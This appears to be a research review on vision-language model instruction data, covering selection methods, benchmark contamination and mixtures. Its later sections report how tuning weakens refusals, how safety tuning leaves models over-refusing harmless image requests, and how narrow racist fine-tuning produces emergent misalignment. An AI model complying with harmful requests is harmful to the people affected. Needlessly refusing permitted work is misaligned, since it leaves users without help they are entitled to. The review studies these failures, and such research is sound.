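A selection method is worth using only if it beats a random sample of the same size. In *Filter Images First, Generate Instructions Later*, Safaei, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) compared their method, PreSel, and seven others with random samples. Unlike most of the others, PreSel chooses images before anyone writes instructions for them, so a builder pays for text only for the selected images.

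PreSel starts with a random 5% of the images, obtains instructions for them and briefly trains a model on the result. This model then shows how much the question matters in each task, such as reading text or answering science questions:

ratio = loss on response given image and question / loss on response given image alone

A low ratio means the question helps a lot, so tasks with a lower average ratio get a larger share of the budget. In a dataset with ten tasks, the weighting formula would give a task averaging 0.4 about 2.6 times as many images as one averaging 0.7. Within each task, PreSel clusters the images by appearance and takes those most similar to their neighbours, which favours typical images over unusual ones.

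The table compares methods from both studies. Each figure is a model's average benchmark score as a percentage of what the same model achieved with the full dataset. The 15% columns come from Safaei and colleagues, and the 25% columns from Hong and colleagues.

| Method | LLaVA-1.5's data, 15% | Vision-Flan, 15% | LLaVA-1.5's data, 25% | Vision-Flan, 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 95.7 | 96.1 | 96.7 | 96.3 |
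| Perplexity (difficulty) | 91.9 | 88.2 | 89.9 | 83.5 |
| IFD (difficulty) | 91.8 | 90.0 | 87.6 | 93.1 |
| CLIP-Score (agreement) | 90.3 | 92.2 | 98.7 | 97.9 |
| TypiClust (clusters) | 96.8 | 92.0 | – | – |
| COINCIDE (clusters) | 95.5 | 97.1 | 96.9 | – |
| PreSel | 97.9 | 100.1 | – | – |
| DICS | – | – | 101.4 | 99.9 |

Choosing examples at random was surprisingly hard to beat. In Safaei and colleagues' tests, random choice outscored six of seven methods on each dataset. The exception was TypiClust on LLaVA-1.5's data and COINCIDE on Vision-Flan, where TypiClust finished four points behind random choice. An eighth method, PreSel, beat random choice by 2.2 points on LLaVA-1.5's data and 4.0 on Vision-Flan. In Hong and colleagues' tests on LLaVA-1.5's data, random choice beat four of eight methods.

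One reason is that a random sample roughly preserves each task's share of the data, while selecting by score can distort it. Safaei and colleagues found that most of the examples selected using IFD came from the original LLaVA-Instruct set, which makes up almost a quarter of LLaVA-1.5's data. A model needs only a few of these, as Xu and colleagues' experiment with 1,000 examples also suggested, so the selection contained more of them than necessary and missed other tasks.

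The rankings also depend on who runs the test. On LLaVA-1.5's data, CLIP-Score scored 5.4 points below random choice in one study and 2.0 points above it in the other. The studies used different sample sizes and shared only some benchmarks, but their results conflicted even on a benchmark they shared, the English version of MMBench. On that benchmark, CLIP-Score's selection scored 51.0 against 61.0 for random choice in Safaei and colleagues' study, and 58.2 against 56.3 in Hong and colleagues'. The models trained on the full dataset scored 66.0 in the first study and 60.2 in the second. Percentages of full-data performance from different papers aren't directly comparable, because a lower full-data score makes it easier for a subset to reach "100%".

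Some of the differences may be noise. In one experiment, Safaei and colleagues clustered the images, gave each task a budget in proportion to its size and chose at random within the clusters. This is almost the same as random sampling, yet it scored 94.9, compared with 95.7 for random sampling. Since two nearly equivalent procedures can differ by 0.8 points, a new method needs a bigger lead to be convincing.

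PreSel's lead is bigger, and its task budgets seem to account for a good part of it. With random picks within clusters, replacing size-based budgets with PreSel's raised the score from 94.9 to 96.9. Picking typical images added another point. Still, each team's method came first in its own comparison, and neither team tested the other's method or ICONS.

### A quarter of six million examples

Most selection studies use LLaVA-1.5's 665,000 examples, which date from 2023. Hong and colleagues also assembled 6 million examples from open datasets and used them to train the pretrained version of InternVL3, an open VLM with 8 billion parameters. The table shows the average over all their benchmarks, again as a percentage of the full-data result, and the raw score on MM-Vet, their only test of open-ended dialogue.

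| Share of examples used | Average | MM-Vet |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 99.3 | 56.9 |
| 25% | 101.5 | 54.5 |
| 50% | 100.3 | 57.2 |
| 75% | 101.9 | 52.9 |
| 85% | 103.1 | 59.1 |
| 100% | 100.0 | 56.2 |

Training on a quarter of the examples gave slightly better results than training on all of them. Keeping 85% gave the best result, so the gain seems to come more from removing the worst examples than from finding a small core of excellent ones. The average goes up and down as the share grows, and MM-Vet jumps by six points between 75% and 85%, which suggests that some of the gaps between rows are due to chance.

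The main results for this dataset include no random sample of the same size, so they don't show how much the selection method improves on random choice. When Hong and colleagues trained Qwen2-VL, a newer model than LLaVA-1.5, on a random quarter of LLaVA-1.5's data, it scored 100.2% of the full-data result. Their selected quarter scored 101.3%. InternVL3 may also be able to match its full-data result with a random sample of the 6 million examples.

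The image part of the score contributed more than the response part. On LLaVA-1.5's data, selecting by the image part alone gave 101.0%, and selecting by the response part alone gave 97.6%. Using the smaller of the two parts as the score gave 101.4%, while adding or multiplying them gave less than 99%. Choosing only for diversity gave 97.0%, about the same as random choice.

The study also does not show that small sets are best overall. The strongest model in the comparison was the official instruction-tuned InternVL3, which scored 109.1% on the same scale. Its developers trained it on a larger collection of 21.7 million examples, though it may also have had other advantages.

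### The case for breadth

In *FineVision*, Wiedmann, Zohar and colleagues (2025) took the opposite approach, merging more than 200 public sources into a collection of 24.3 million samples with 17.3 million images. They used Claude to help convert each source to a common format, and people checked every conversion script and a sample of its output. The team removed corrupted images, garbled text and empty answers, but otherwise kept most of the data.

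They trained a model with 460 million parameters separately on this collection and on three earlier ones, for the same number of steps each time, and averaged its accuracy on 11 benchmarks.

| Collection | Samples | Images | Balance of images | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineVision | 24.3 million | 17.3 million | 182.5 | 49.6 |
| Cambrian-7M | 7.1 million | 5.4 million | 152.7 | 44.6 |
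| The Cauldron | 1.8 million | 2.0 million | 129.2 | 38.9 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 3.9 million | 2.5 million | 87.1 | 35.9 |

The fourth column is a statistic called the participation ratio, which measures how evenly a collection's images vary. Wiedmann and colleagues turned every image into a vector and calculated how much the vectors varied in each independent direction:

participation ratio = (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ)² / (v₁² + v₂² + … + vₙ²)

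Here v₁ is the variation in the first direction, v₂ in the second, and so on. If four directions each have a variation of 1, the ratio is 16 / 4 = 4. If the variations are 7, 1, 1 and 1, the ratio drops to 100 / 52, or about 1.9, because one kind of difference dominates. A collection with thousands of cats and dogs but only a few of every other animal would have this problem.

FineVision and Cambrian-7M were almost equal on a second statistic, which measures how many kinds of variation a collection contains, so FineVision's advantage was in balance. Across the four collections, accuracy rises with balance but not always with size. LLaVA-OneVision has twice as many samples as The Cauldron but scored three points lower. The collections differ in many other ways, so this comparison can't establish what caused the differences in accuracy, but it shows that adding samples is not enough to raise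 it.

Breadth also brought in skills that the older collections lacked, and that no selection method could have found in them. FineVision includes screenshots paired with actions such as clicking and typing, from which a model can learn to operate software. After further training on one such dataset, the 460-million-parameter model got 48% on ScreenSpot-V2, a test of finding the right place on a screen. A similar model of about the same size got 24%, and one four times as large got 41%.

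Wiedmann and colleagues then tried to improve the collection by filtering it. They had language models score every turn (a question with its answer) from 1 to 5 on four criteria:

- whether the text was well formatted
- whether the answer was relevant to the question
- whether the question depended on visual information
- whether the image contained what the question asked about

They removed the turns that scored below various thresholds, on one criterion at a time and on all four together. Training on the unfiltered data generally worked as well or better. They concluded that keeping the data broad was better than filtering it aggressively.

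This is weaker evidence against selection than it first appears. The scores did little to distinguish the turns, since 97.2% got 4 or 5 for formatting and over 85% did for relevance. None of the four prompts asked the judge to compare the answer with the image, so a fluent answer that called a black car red could score well on all of them. Mathematics scored lower than other categories on all four criteria, so a strict threshold would also have changed the balance between tasks, removing a lot of mathematics along with any bad examples. Wiedmann and colleagues limit the finding to their own prompt-based scores and point to other studies in which different filters helped.

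### Test images in the training data

Merging many sources increases the risk of contamination, which is overlap between training and test data. A model trained on a test image, perhaps with its question and answer, can score well through memorization. If contamination explained FineVision's lead over the older collections, that lead would be little evidence that its data is better.

Wiedmann and colleagues compared the training images with those in 66 public benchmarks. They converted each image into a vector designed for detecting copies and flagged every training image whose cosine similarity to a test image was at least 0.95. They then removed the flagged images from each collection and retrained the model.

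| Collection | Images flagged | Drop in score after removal (points) |
|---|---|---|
| FineVision | 1.02% | 1.6 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 2.15% | 2.7 |
| Cambrian-7M | 2.29% | 3.7 |
| The Cauldron | 3.05% | 2.8 |

FineVision had the lowest rate and the smallest drop, so cleaning widened its lead. The drops are large given how few images were removed. In Safaei and colleagues' tests, leaving out a random 85% of LLaVA-1.5's data reduced performance by about 4%, whereas here removing 2% or 3% of the images lowered scores by about three points. The most likely explanation is that the models had memorised test material. Another possibility is that the flagged images came from the datasets most similar to the tests, so removing them took away relevant training examples.

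The detector wrongly flagged charts that used the same template but contained different numbers, and it missed some copies of hand drawings. It also checks only images, so it can't detect whether the training data includes the test question as well.

Because FineVision is so much larger, its low rate still amounts to about 176,000 images, compared with about 61,000 in The Cauldron. Wiedmann and colleagues left these images in the released collection because similarity doesn't prove that a sample is contaminated, but they also published the tools for finding them. Anyone who trains on the standard download without removing them will probably get inflated benchmark scores.

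Contamination could also distort data selection. An influence score gives higher values to examples that lower the loss on a test, and a copy of a test question would lower it more than almost any other example.

### Setting the mixture

A data mixture is the share of each kind of data in a training set. Builders can change it without discarding anything, for example by showing the model each chart twice and each caption once. *MaD-Mix* (2026) treats choosing the mixture as a separate step after cleaning and filtering, and calculates a weight for each skill-specific dataset from a partly trained model's internal vectors. Methods for text-only models usually find the weights by training small trial models, which is awkward for VLMs because their training has several stages. *MaD-Mix* also has to compare datasets that contain images with datasets that don't.

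Others change the unit they weigh. *CLIVO* learns what share of the mix to give each cluster of similar instructions. Xie and colleagues score each dataset as a whole, which keeps the calculation manageable with hundreds of sources. They criticise other builders for relying too heavily on quality filtering, then combining everything that passes without checking how difficult, varied or repetitive it is.

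*DataComp-VLM*, by Farina, Udandarao and colleagues (2026), is the largest test of mixing against filtering. They collected 160 datasets containing 6 trillion tokens of text and images, and set up a common benchmark for comparing ways to use them. The models have 1 billion to 8 billion parameters and train on 6.25 billion to 200 billion tokens. They found that mixing mattered more than filtering, and that mixtures with a lot of instruction data improved more with scale than those with a lot of captions.

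The study covers the whole training mix, including captions, text without images and documents that interleave text with pictures, so it does not directly test how to choose examples for a separate instruction-tuning stage. According to the model card for mlfoundations' *dcvlm-2b-model*, one of the models released with the study, the mix was 70% visual instruction data, 15% text only, 10% captions and 5% documents. Although most of this mix was instruction data, the card includes a warning not to expect the model to follow instructions reliably, because it has not been tuned as an assistant.

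The card compares this 2-billion-parameter model with one trained on FineVision, using the same design and 25 billion tokens each.

| Type of test | FineVision | DataComp-VLM mixture |
|---|---|---|
| General understanding | 55.3 | 62.3 |
| Knowledge | 62.6 | 60.5 |
| Text in images and charts | 51.9 | 45.8 |
| Vision-centred tasks | 45.8 | 47.3 |
| Several languages | 40.6 | 44.2 |
| Text only | 46.3 | 47.8 |
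| Average over 33 tests | 50.6 | 51.7 |

The new mixture beats FineVision by only 1.1 points on average. It scores 7.0 points higher in general understanding but 6.1 points lower in reading text and charts, so a company that wants to process invoices would do better with FineVision at this scale. Which mixture ranks higher overall depends on how many tests of each type go into the average.

With 8 billion parameters and 200 billion tokens, the lead grew to 5.4 points, and the larger model averaged 63.6%. This fits Farina and colleagues' finding that good mixtures gain with scale. Repetition may also contribute, because a run of 200 billion tokens probably has to go through FineVision several times, while the DataComp-VLM pool is many times larger and can supply more new data.

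### A data company's case for curation

The biggest reported gain comes from DatologyAI, which sells data curation and so has a commercial interest in showing that it works. Its *20/20 Vision Language Models* (2026) starts with about 10 million single-image examples from MAmmoTH-VL, the partly rewritten collection by Guo and colleagues. The company trained two models of the same design on 25 billion tokens each, one using the original examples and the other using its curated version. At 2 billion parameters, the curated data raised the average score on 20 public benchmarks by 11.7 points. The gain was 13.0 points at 1 billion parameters and 14.0 at 4 billion.

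The comparison is well controlled in some respects. The company removed test material from both training sets and repeated the training with different random seeds. With the curated data, the variation between seeds within each type of skill also fell by about two-thirds, from 2.47 points to 0.82.

But "curation" here includes more than choosing examples. The company removed duplicates, filtered the rest, changed the mixture to suit chosen targets, and generated synthetic data, some of it for particular skills. The 11.7 points are the combined effect of these steps, so they can't be compared directly with PreSel's 2.2 points, which come from selection.

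The gains behind the average were also very uneven. The company had used the task formats of 11 benchmarks to guide its mixture or its synthetic data, and the average on these rose by 15.4 points, from 55.1 to 70.5. Four of the 11 test whether a model can locate things in an image, and without those four the gain falls to 4.8 points. On the nine benchmarks that had not guided the curation, the average rose by 7.2 points, from 52.2 to 59.4. Across all the benchmarks except the four location tests, the average gain was about 6 points.

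That gain is still considerable, and all nine unguided benchmarks improved. One of them, BLINK, rose by 3.1 points even though it requires models to compare several images and the training data contained only single images. The company also says it tuned its filters to keep varied and rare but useful examples instead of maximising average quality, which is close to what Wiedmann and colleagues recommend.

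### Why the results disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from how long the models train. Hong and colleagues, like Safaei and colleagues, show the model each selected example once, so a model trained on a quarter of the data gets a quarter of the training. This design shows how little data is enough. Wiedmann and colleagues and DatologyAI compare datasets at a fixed amount of training, repeating the smaller sets, which shows which data makes the best use of that training. A builder could reasonably choose a small subset for a quick adaptation and a broad collection for a long training run.

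FineVision's training curve supports this explanation. The model trained on FineVision lagged behind the others for the first few thousand steps and overtook them all only after about one pass through the data. If Wiedmann and colleagues had stopped training early, they would have concluded that the smaller collections were better.

The benefit of filtering may also depend on how clean the original pool is. Filtering clearly helps with raw web data, where many captions have nothing to do with their images, and it should help less with instruction datasets that people have already checked. The selection results don't show this consistently. Vision-Flan's answers come mostly from people, yet PreSel's advantage over random choice was larger there (4.0 points) than on LLaVA-1.5's data (2.2 points). DICS's advantage was smaller on Vision-Flan (3.6 points) than on LLaVA-1.5's data (4.7 points).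 Redundancy may matter as much as errors, because a clean dataset can still contain thousands of nearly identical examples.

Model size explains only part of the difference between these results. Wiedmann and colleagues tested filtering only on a very small model, which might need more examples of each skill than a large one. But Farina and colleagues found that mixing mattered more than filtering in models with up to 8 billion parameters, and DatologyAI's gains showed no clear trend with model size on the 20 public benchmarks, though they grew with size on the company's own test suite. What a model has already learned may matter more than its size. Dropping a random three-quarters of LLaVA-1.5's data lowered the smaller LLaVA-1.5's performance by about 3% but did not lower the performance of Qwen2-VL, a stronger model with the same number of parameters.

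The two sides also mean different things by filtering. Wiedmann and colleagues tested thresholds on scores that a judge model assigned from a short prompt. Hong and colleagues measured how the model's own predictions changed when they removed the image or the response. The failure of the judge's scores is little evidence about whether the second method works. Any filter also changes the mixture, even if its designer doesn't intend it to, as IFD did when it filled its selection with LLaVA-Instruct examples.

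This last point makes the dispute narrower than it looks. PreSel sets a budget for each task, DICS spreads out its choices, DatologyAI adjusts its mixture, and FineVision was the best balanced of the four collections compared in its paper. Balance alone was not enough, since choosing only for diversity did no better than choosing at random in Hong and colleagues' tests. But the methods that fell furthest behind a random sample were mostly those that ranked examples by a single score without considering what kinds of example they left out.

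## How instruction data changes what a model refuses

Developers usually build an open VLM on a language model that already refuses harmful requests, such as those for help with fraud. Instruction tuning on ordinary pictures and questions can unintentionally weaken those refusals.

Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*, sent the same text-only requests to LLaVA-1.5 and to Vicuna, the language model it was built on, and compared how often each answered. One of their tests, XSTest, has 200 harmful questions and 250 harmless ones that only sound harmful, such as how to shoot a photo. The smaller Vicuna answered 9.5% of the harmful questions, and its LLaVA-1.5 counterpart answered 26.5%. LLaVA-1.5 also answered more of the harmless questions, 91.2% against 74.0%, so tuning had made the model more likely to answer in general.

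Refusals were even rarer when the prompt included a picture. LLaVA-1.5 answered 87.5% of the harmful requests that Zong and colleagues paired with harmless photographs, and 90.4% of those in FigStep, a test that presents harmful requests as pictures of text.

Researchers have proposed four causes of weakened refusals: harmful examples in the instruction data, forgetting, a shift in the model's internal vectors when it receives an image, and a lack of refusals in the data. Several could operate at once.

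### Harmful examples in the data

A safety classifier flagged 247 items in LLaVA-1.5's training data, about one in 2,700, though it probably missed some. The flagged items included sexual material, insults aimed at religions and attempts to get a chatbot to break its rules. Zong and colleagues removed these items and retrained the models with both full fine-tuning and LoRA. LoRA leaves the original parameters fixed and trains a small add-on called an adapter.

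| Model | Harmful XSTest questions answered, 7B | 13B |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, before tuning | 9.5% | 5.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5, full fine-tuning | 26.5% | 10.0% |
| The same, cleaned data | 22.5% | 6.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5, LoRA | 31.0% | 14.5% |
| The same, cleaned data | 21.5% | 10.5% |

With full fine-tuning, cleaning the data undid 4 of the 17 points of damage in the smaller model and 3.5 of the 4.5 points in the larger one. The larger model's improvement amounts to only seven questions.

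In *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) removed every LLaVA training item whose text or image a classifier flagged as unsafe, then tuned Llama 2 Chat, a language model with strong safety training, on the rest. The model's rate of unsafe answers to written requests still rose from 10.4% to 54.4%. The classifier that filtered the text also labeled the answers, so it would probably have missed the same kinds of harm in both. Harmful examples can worsen the loss of safety, but they don't seem to be its main cause.

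### Forgetting

Forgetting means that new training overwrites what the language model had learned about refusing. Lee and colleagues tested the model every 400 steps and found that it gave unsafe answers to text more often as tuning went on, while its general language ability hardly changed. They then repeated the tuning with layers 6 to 14 frozen, because earlier research had linked these layers to recognising harmful requests. This reduced the rise in unsafe answers, mostly on text. Freezing other layers did not help in the same way.

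The evidence on how much a model forgets is mixed. *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs* (Zou, Kang and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which the tuned language model lost very little of its safety. The disagreement may be partly due to the choice of test. On AdvBench, a set of openly harmful instructions, Zong and colleagues saw the share the model answered rise only from 3.3% to 6.5%, much less than on XSTest.

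Researchers also disagree about whether changing more parameters causes more forgetting. *A Survey of Safety on Large Vision-Language Models* (Ye, Rong and colleagues, 2025) reports that it does. But in Zong and colleagues' tests on the original data, LoRA did more damage than full fine-tuning, even though it trains far fewer parameters. The difference nearly disappeared in the smaller model once the data was clean, which suggests that LoRA had learned more from the few harmful examples.

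### A shift when an image enters

A language model with safety training represents harmful and harmless requests differently, and a simple classifier can tell them apart from the model's internal vectors. Zou and colleagues trained such classifiers on LLaVA-1.5 and another early VLM. To separate the effect of including an image from the effect of what the image shows, they made a text version of every input by replacing the image with a caption.

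The classifiers were right about 90% of the time on the text versions but only about 65% of the time on those with pictures. When Zou and colleagues applied a classifier trained on text to inputs with pictures, it labelled about 70% of the harmful requests as safe. The further an image moved a harmful request towards the "safe" side, the more likely the model was to answer it. Removing that part of the movement while the model ran made it safer without further training.

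The direction of the shift is less certain. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026) found that both safe and unsafe images moved the vectors towards the direction associated with refusing. Subtracting what the images had in common made the safe and unsafe ones easier to separate. Both studies found that a boundary learned from text fits poorly when the input includes an image, but they disagree about which side of it the images end up on.

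Some failures have more to do with reasoning than with a habit of refusing. In *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost*, Dehghan Tarzjani, Azizi and colleagues (2026) made pairs of images that differed in one small region, such as a traffic light turned from green to red, and asked three VLMs whether a request like "Can I cross now?" was safe. The models judged 78 unsafe images as safe. In 61 of those cases, the model correctly answered a direct question about the hazard, such as whether the light was red, but didn't use that information in its verdict. Increasing attention from the text after the image to the relevant patches corrected 32 of 59 such errors.

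### Data that contains no refusals

Nearly every response in an ordinary instruction dataset does what the user asked, so a model could learn to always answer questions that come with a picture. Wang, Guan and colleagues (2025) call this a compliance bias and test it in *Do We Really Need Curated Malicious Data for Safety Alignment*.

Researchers took 2,000 harmless conversations about medical images and replaced one answer in each with "I'm sorry, but I cannot assist with your request". They mixed these with 5,000 ordinary examples and tuned several vision-language models on the combined data. Nothing in the new data concerned safety, and the refusals made no sense in context. Even so, the smaller LLaVA-1.5 began refusing most harmful requests with pictures. The share it answered fell from 100% to 0.2% on FigStep and from 96.4% to 5.6% on MM-SafetyBench. It still answered 90.4% of the harmless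 XSTest questions, down from 92.0%.

If the model had just copied the share of refusals in its data, it would have refused about 29% of both harmful and harmless requests. Instead it refused most of the harmful ones and few of the harmless ones, so it must have kept some ability to tell them apart. This is the best evidence that forgetting is not the complete explanation, at least for requests with images. On harmful written questions, where forgetting would matter most, the refusal rate rose only from 75.5% to 82.0%.

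As a side effect, the training also made the model refuse about 12% of the requests in one ordinary instruction dataset, possibly because many of the medical examples had asked for image descriptions. The amount of refusal data also mattered. When Wang and colleagues made these refusals only 2% or 5% of LLaVA-1.5's full instruction data, the model still answered more than 99% of FigStep requests.

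Features of the data other than the refusals it contains also affect what a model refuses. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Picky LLMs and Unreliable RMs*, tuned text-only models on entirely harmless datasets and then sent them harmful requests strengthened by known attack techniques. Llama 3 gave unsafe answers to 36.7% of these requests before tuning, 95.8% after tuning on medical questions and 29.0% after tuning on questions about Singaporean culture.

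The Singapore data had neatly itemised answers, and thousands of them contained phrases such as "as an AI". When Li and colleagues gave the medical answers a similar layout, the rate of unsafe answers fell from 95.8% to 70.3%. When they removed the identity phrases from a reformatted version of the Singapore data, the rate rose from 33.5% to 90.4%. The phrases had a much smaller effect in the two other models they tested. Such phrases are common in refusals, which may be why training on them helps a model keep refusing.

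### Repair with safety data: VLGuard

VLGuard, which Zong and colleagues released in 2024, was the first public safety dataset made for tuning VLMs. Its training set has 2,000 images, 977 of them harmful and 1,023 harmless. Each harmful image has one instruction with a response explaining the problem. Each harmless image has two instructions, one that the model should answer and one that it should refuse. GPT-4V wrote the roughly 3,000 pairs of instructions and responses.

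The table shows the smaller LLaVA-1.5 with VLGuard added to its instruction data or used in a short extra round of tuning.

| Training | Harmful requests about harmless images answered | Harmful images not refused | Harmless XSTest questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 87.5% | 72.6% | 91.2% |
| VLGuard mixed into the instruction data | 0.9% | 0.9% | 82.4% |
| Extra round, VLGuard and 5,000 ordinary examples | 0.9% | 0.2% | 80.8% |
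| Extra round, VLGuard alone | 0.5% | 0.0% | 41.6% |

The share of FigStep requests the model answered fell from 90.4% to zero with either mixed approach. The extra round with ordinary examples took less than an hour on two A100 processors, and the model's average on general image tests rose slightly, from 61.4 to 62.8. But refusals of harmless questions roughly doubled, from 8.8% to 19.2%. Without ordinary examples, the model refused most harmless questions. With a text-only safety dataset instead, the model still answered 87.0% of FigStep requests.

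Wang and colleagues tested which features of VLGuard mattered. Replacing its pictures with unrelated ones, or its explanations with one stock apology, barely changed the results for most models. They concluded that the content of safety data matters little, but the two studies together suggest that it does matter when refusals are scarce, because relevant examples seem to teach refusal with far less data. VLGuard made up only about 0.3% of the mixed training data and still stopped every FigStep request, while medical refusals at 5% stopped almost none.

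### Over-refusal

Researchers measure over-refusal as the share of harmless requests that a model refuses. This figure is useful only alongside results on harmful requests.

XSTest covers only text. For images, Ding, Li and colleagues (2025) used MSSBench in *Rethinking Bottlenecks in Safety Fine-Tuning of Vision Language Models*. MSSBench pairs each request with one image that makes it safe and another that makes it unsafe. After an extra round of VLGuard tuning, Qwen2-VL-7B handled 62.1% of the unsafe situations properly, up from 5.0%, but its success in the safe situations fell from 99.2% to 64.4%.

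To find out what was triggering the refusals, Ding and colleagues sent the model the harmless requests as text alone, with the matching picture and with a blank white image. It refused 17.6%, 32.6% and 42.2% of them, respectively. The presence of any image had become a reason to refuse. The model was still considerably more cautious in the unsafe situations than in the safe ones, so their argument that it wasn't recognising danger at all is slightly overstated.

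The side effects were also worse than in LLaVA-1.5. Qwen2-VL-7B's score on MMMU, a test of university-level questions, fell from 51.0 to 41.6, and its score on a test with several images per question fell from 62.9 to 45.8. Although VLGuard nearly solved the problem for a 2023 model, its side effects may be even worse in newer models. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models*, published in October 2026, cites an experiment in which VLGuard tuning raised Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking's refusal rate on MOSSBench, a set of harmless requests, from 21% to 95%.

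Combining two models can limit the damage. Lee and colleagues averaged the parameters of a VLM tuned on VLGuard (weighted 40%) and one tuned on ordinary conversations (weighted 60%). The merged model was about as safe as the VLGuard model and kept most of the other model's ability on image tests.

### Teaching a model to reason about risk

Ding and colleagues suspected that VLGuard's refusals caused the problem, because most begin with "I'm sorry" and so teach the model to apologise without examining the picture. They had a large VLM rewrite these responses to explain why the input was unsafe before giving a safe reply. Trained on the new responses, Qwen2-VL-7B became more helpful but less cautious. It handled 91.2% of MSSBench's safe situations properly instead of 64.4%, but only 23.0% of the unsafe ones instead of 62.1%.

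They also concluded that the examples were too easy, since most contained an obviously unsafe element. Their Multi-Image Safety dataset has 4,000 training items and a main test set of 2,185. Each test item has two images and a neutral request, and a model can recognize the risk only by considering them together. For instance, a camera and a bedroom are both harmless, but a request that connects them may involve secret filming.

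Language models wrote the requests, an image generator made most of the pictures, and people and GPT-4o checked and sorted the results. InternVL2.5-78B wrote the training responses, each containing a description of the images, an explanation of what the request would mean in practice and a safe reply. Ding and colleagues added 500 ordinary examples and tuned the smaller InternVL2.5-8B on the mixture. The tuned model gave far fewer unsafe answers on several safety tests, and its average accuracy on five general benchmarks rose by 0.83 points.

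Untuned models did badly on the new test; MiniCPM-V 2.6, an open VLM, gave unsafe answers to about 94% of the items. The tuned model had an advantage because its training data came from the same pipeline as the test, though harmful intent was more explicit in the training requests than in the test. *MSR-Align* (2025), which trains models to reason from written safety policies, also reports better safety with no loss of general reasoning.

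Another approach uses no refusals or safety labels. In *Visual Self-Fulfilling Alignment*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) generated 700 images with a threatening atmosphere and wrote 4,200 neutral questions and answers about them, such as what a scene shows. Tuning on these reduced both unsafe answers and over-refusal. Their explanation, that the images make a model more vigilant, is speculative, but the result suggests that safety tuning does not always require explicit refusals.

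### Harmful data from one narrow domain

The damage described so far came from ordinary data. In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, Gulati and Raval (2026) studied data that is harmful but covers a single subject. They paired photographs of faces with leading questions and racist answers, then tuned Gemma3-4B, a Google VLM with 4 billion parameters, on 1,500 of these examples. They tested the tuned model on 250 everyday questions about unrelated photographs and 150 general questions without images.

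Gulati and Raval generated three answers to each question, and another VLM scored each answer from 0 to 100 for misalignment. A score of 0 means the VLM found nothing wrong, 40 to 49 means partial compliance with something the model should refuse, and 70 to 79 means clearly harmful content with no hesitation. They kept the worst score for each question and averaged those scores over all the questions, so the result is an average severity, not the percentage of harmful answers. An adapter's rank sets how many parameters it has.

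| Fine-tuning | Questions with images | Text-only questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.4 | – |
| Rank 8, all examples harmful | 39.1 | 1.2 |
| Rank 128, all examples harmful | 70.7 | 41.2 |
| Rank 256, all examples harmful | 71.4 | – |
| Rank 128, 10% of examples harmful | 39.1 | – |

Training on one kind of prejudice made the model behave badly on questions about zebras and street scenes. Researchers call this emergent misalignment and first described it in text-only models they had tuned to write insecure code. A second round of tuning on about 2,000 harmless examples from another domain lowered the score only from 70.7 to 40.8.

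The gap between 70.7 and 41.2 probably overstates the effect of images. The two tests used different questions, and every training example included a picture, so the image test resembled the training more closely. The judge also had instructions to count misdescribing a picture as misalignment and to choose the higher score when in doubt. One answer that described a skydiving scene not in the photograph scored 95. Some of the 70.7 may therefore reflect the model getting worse at describing images.

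The 10% result implies that about 150 harmful examples could do substantial damage, if the training set stayed at 1,500 examples. This result needs confirmation, because the paper gives the same score and margin of error, 39.12 ± 1.51, for the rank-8 model trained only on harmful examples. One of the two entries may be a copying error.

Emergent misalignment also occurs in larger models and in text-only ones, but these scores come from one 4-billion-parameter model, so they are weak evidence of how badly a larger one would be affected. They also don't show what a few stray harmful items do in a large dataset, because ten per cent is hundreds of times the share that the classifier found in LLaVA-1.5's data. The closest real case is a company adapting a finished model with its own small dataset, where a few dozen bad examples could make up a large share. Deliberate poisoning is a separate question.

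### Good data that weakens safety

An instruction dataset can be accurate, varied and free of harmful content and still make a model less safe. The data Lee and colleagues filtered was harmless as far as their classifiers could tell, and Li and colleagues' medical questions were harmless too. The usual quality scores would not reveal the problem, because they rate the examples in a dataset and don't measure whether refusals are missing.

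Some filters could make things worse by discarding examples of refusals. If a dataset pairs a harmful written request with an unrelated photograph, a model can predict the refusal from the text alone. The example's visual necessity is then close to zero, so a filter like Dong and colleagues' would discard it.

Builders have to inspect the data and also test the tuned model, both with and without images. When Lee and colleagues mixed VLGuard into LLaVA's instruction data, unsafe answers fell to 3.1% on image tests but remained at 44.8% on text. Gulati and Raval's rank-8 model had the opposite problem, scoring 39.1 on questions with images and a nearly perfect 1.2 on text.

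## What the data costs and who can tamper with it

Builders of instruction data pay for human labour, a teacher model's output, checking and computation. Some security researchers argue that these costs make VLMs easier to attack, because they encourage builders to use data made by strangers.

### Human labour

Deitke and colleagues don't say what they paid for PixMo, but its 1.3 million transcripts of spoken descriptions allow a rough estimate of the labour. At 60 to 90 seconds each, the descriptions took 21,700 to 32,500 hours to record. Students who annotated texts for *From Variance to Invariance* (2026) earned €18.30 an hour. At that wage, the recordings would cost roughly €400,000 to €600,000, not counting the questions, clicks and corrections that PixMo also needed.

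Some projects pay much less. Annotators for *MRMR* (2025), a test of whether models can find documents relevant to expert-level questions, earned a base rate of $7 an hour. They spent 10 minutes on each question and validators spent another 4, which comes to about $1.63 a question.

Annotators' pay can be the smaller part of the cost. For *Multilingual Multimodal Software Developer for Code Generation* (2025), annotators received about $3 for each of roughly 300 programming problems, but the whole process, including quality checks, cost about $2,700, or $9 a problem. In *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026), the largest single cost was training new annotators, who typically needed 1.5 to 3 months of paid practice to reach 90% accuracy on test material.

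*Learning What Matters* (2025) estimates the annotation time for LLaVA-1.5's 665,000 examples at 1,902 hours, assuming 10.3 seconds for an image with four or five questions and answers. This looks far too low, because nobody could write that much in ten seconds, and a single PixMo description takes about six times as long.

### Teacher models, checking and computation

Short responses from an open teacher model cost very little. *How to Instruct Your Robot* (2026) used Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B to describe video clips of robots at work. Hosting companies typically charge $0.13 per million input tokens and $0.52 per million output tokens for this model, so a million descriptions would cost about $1,100.

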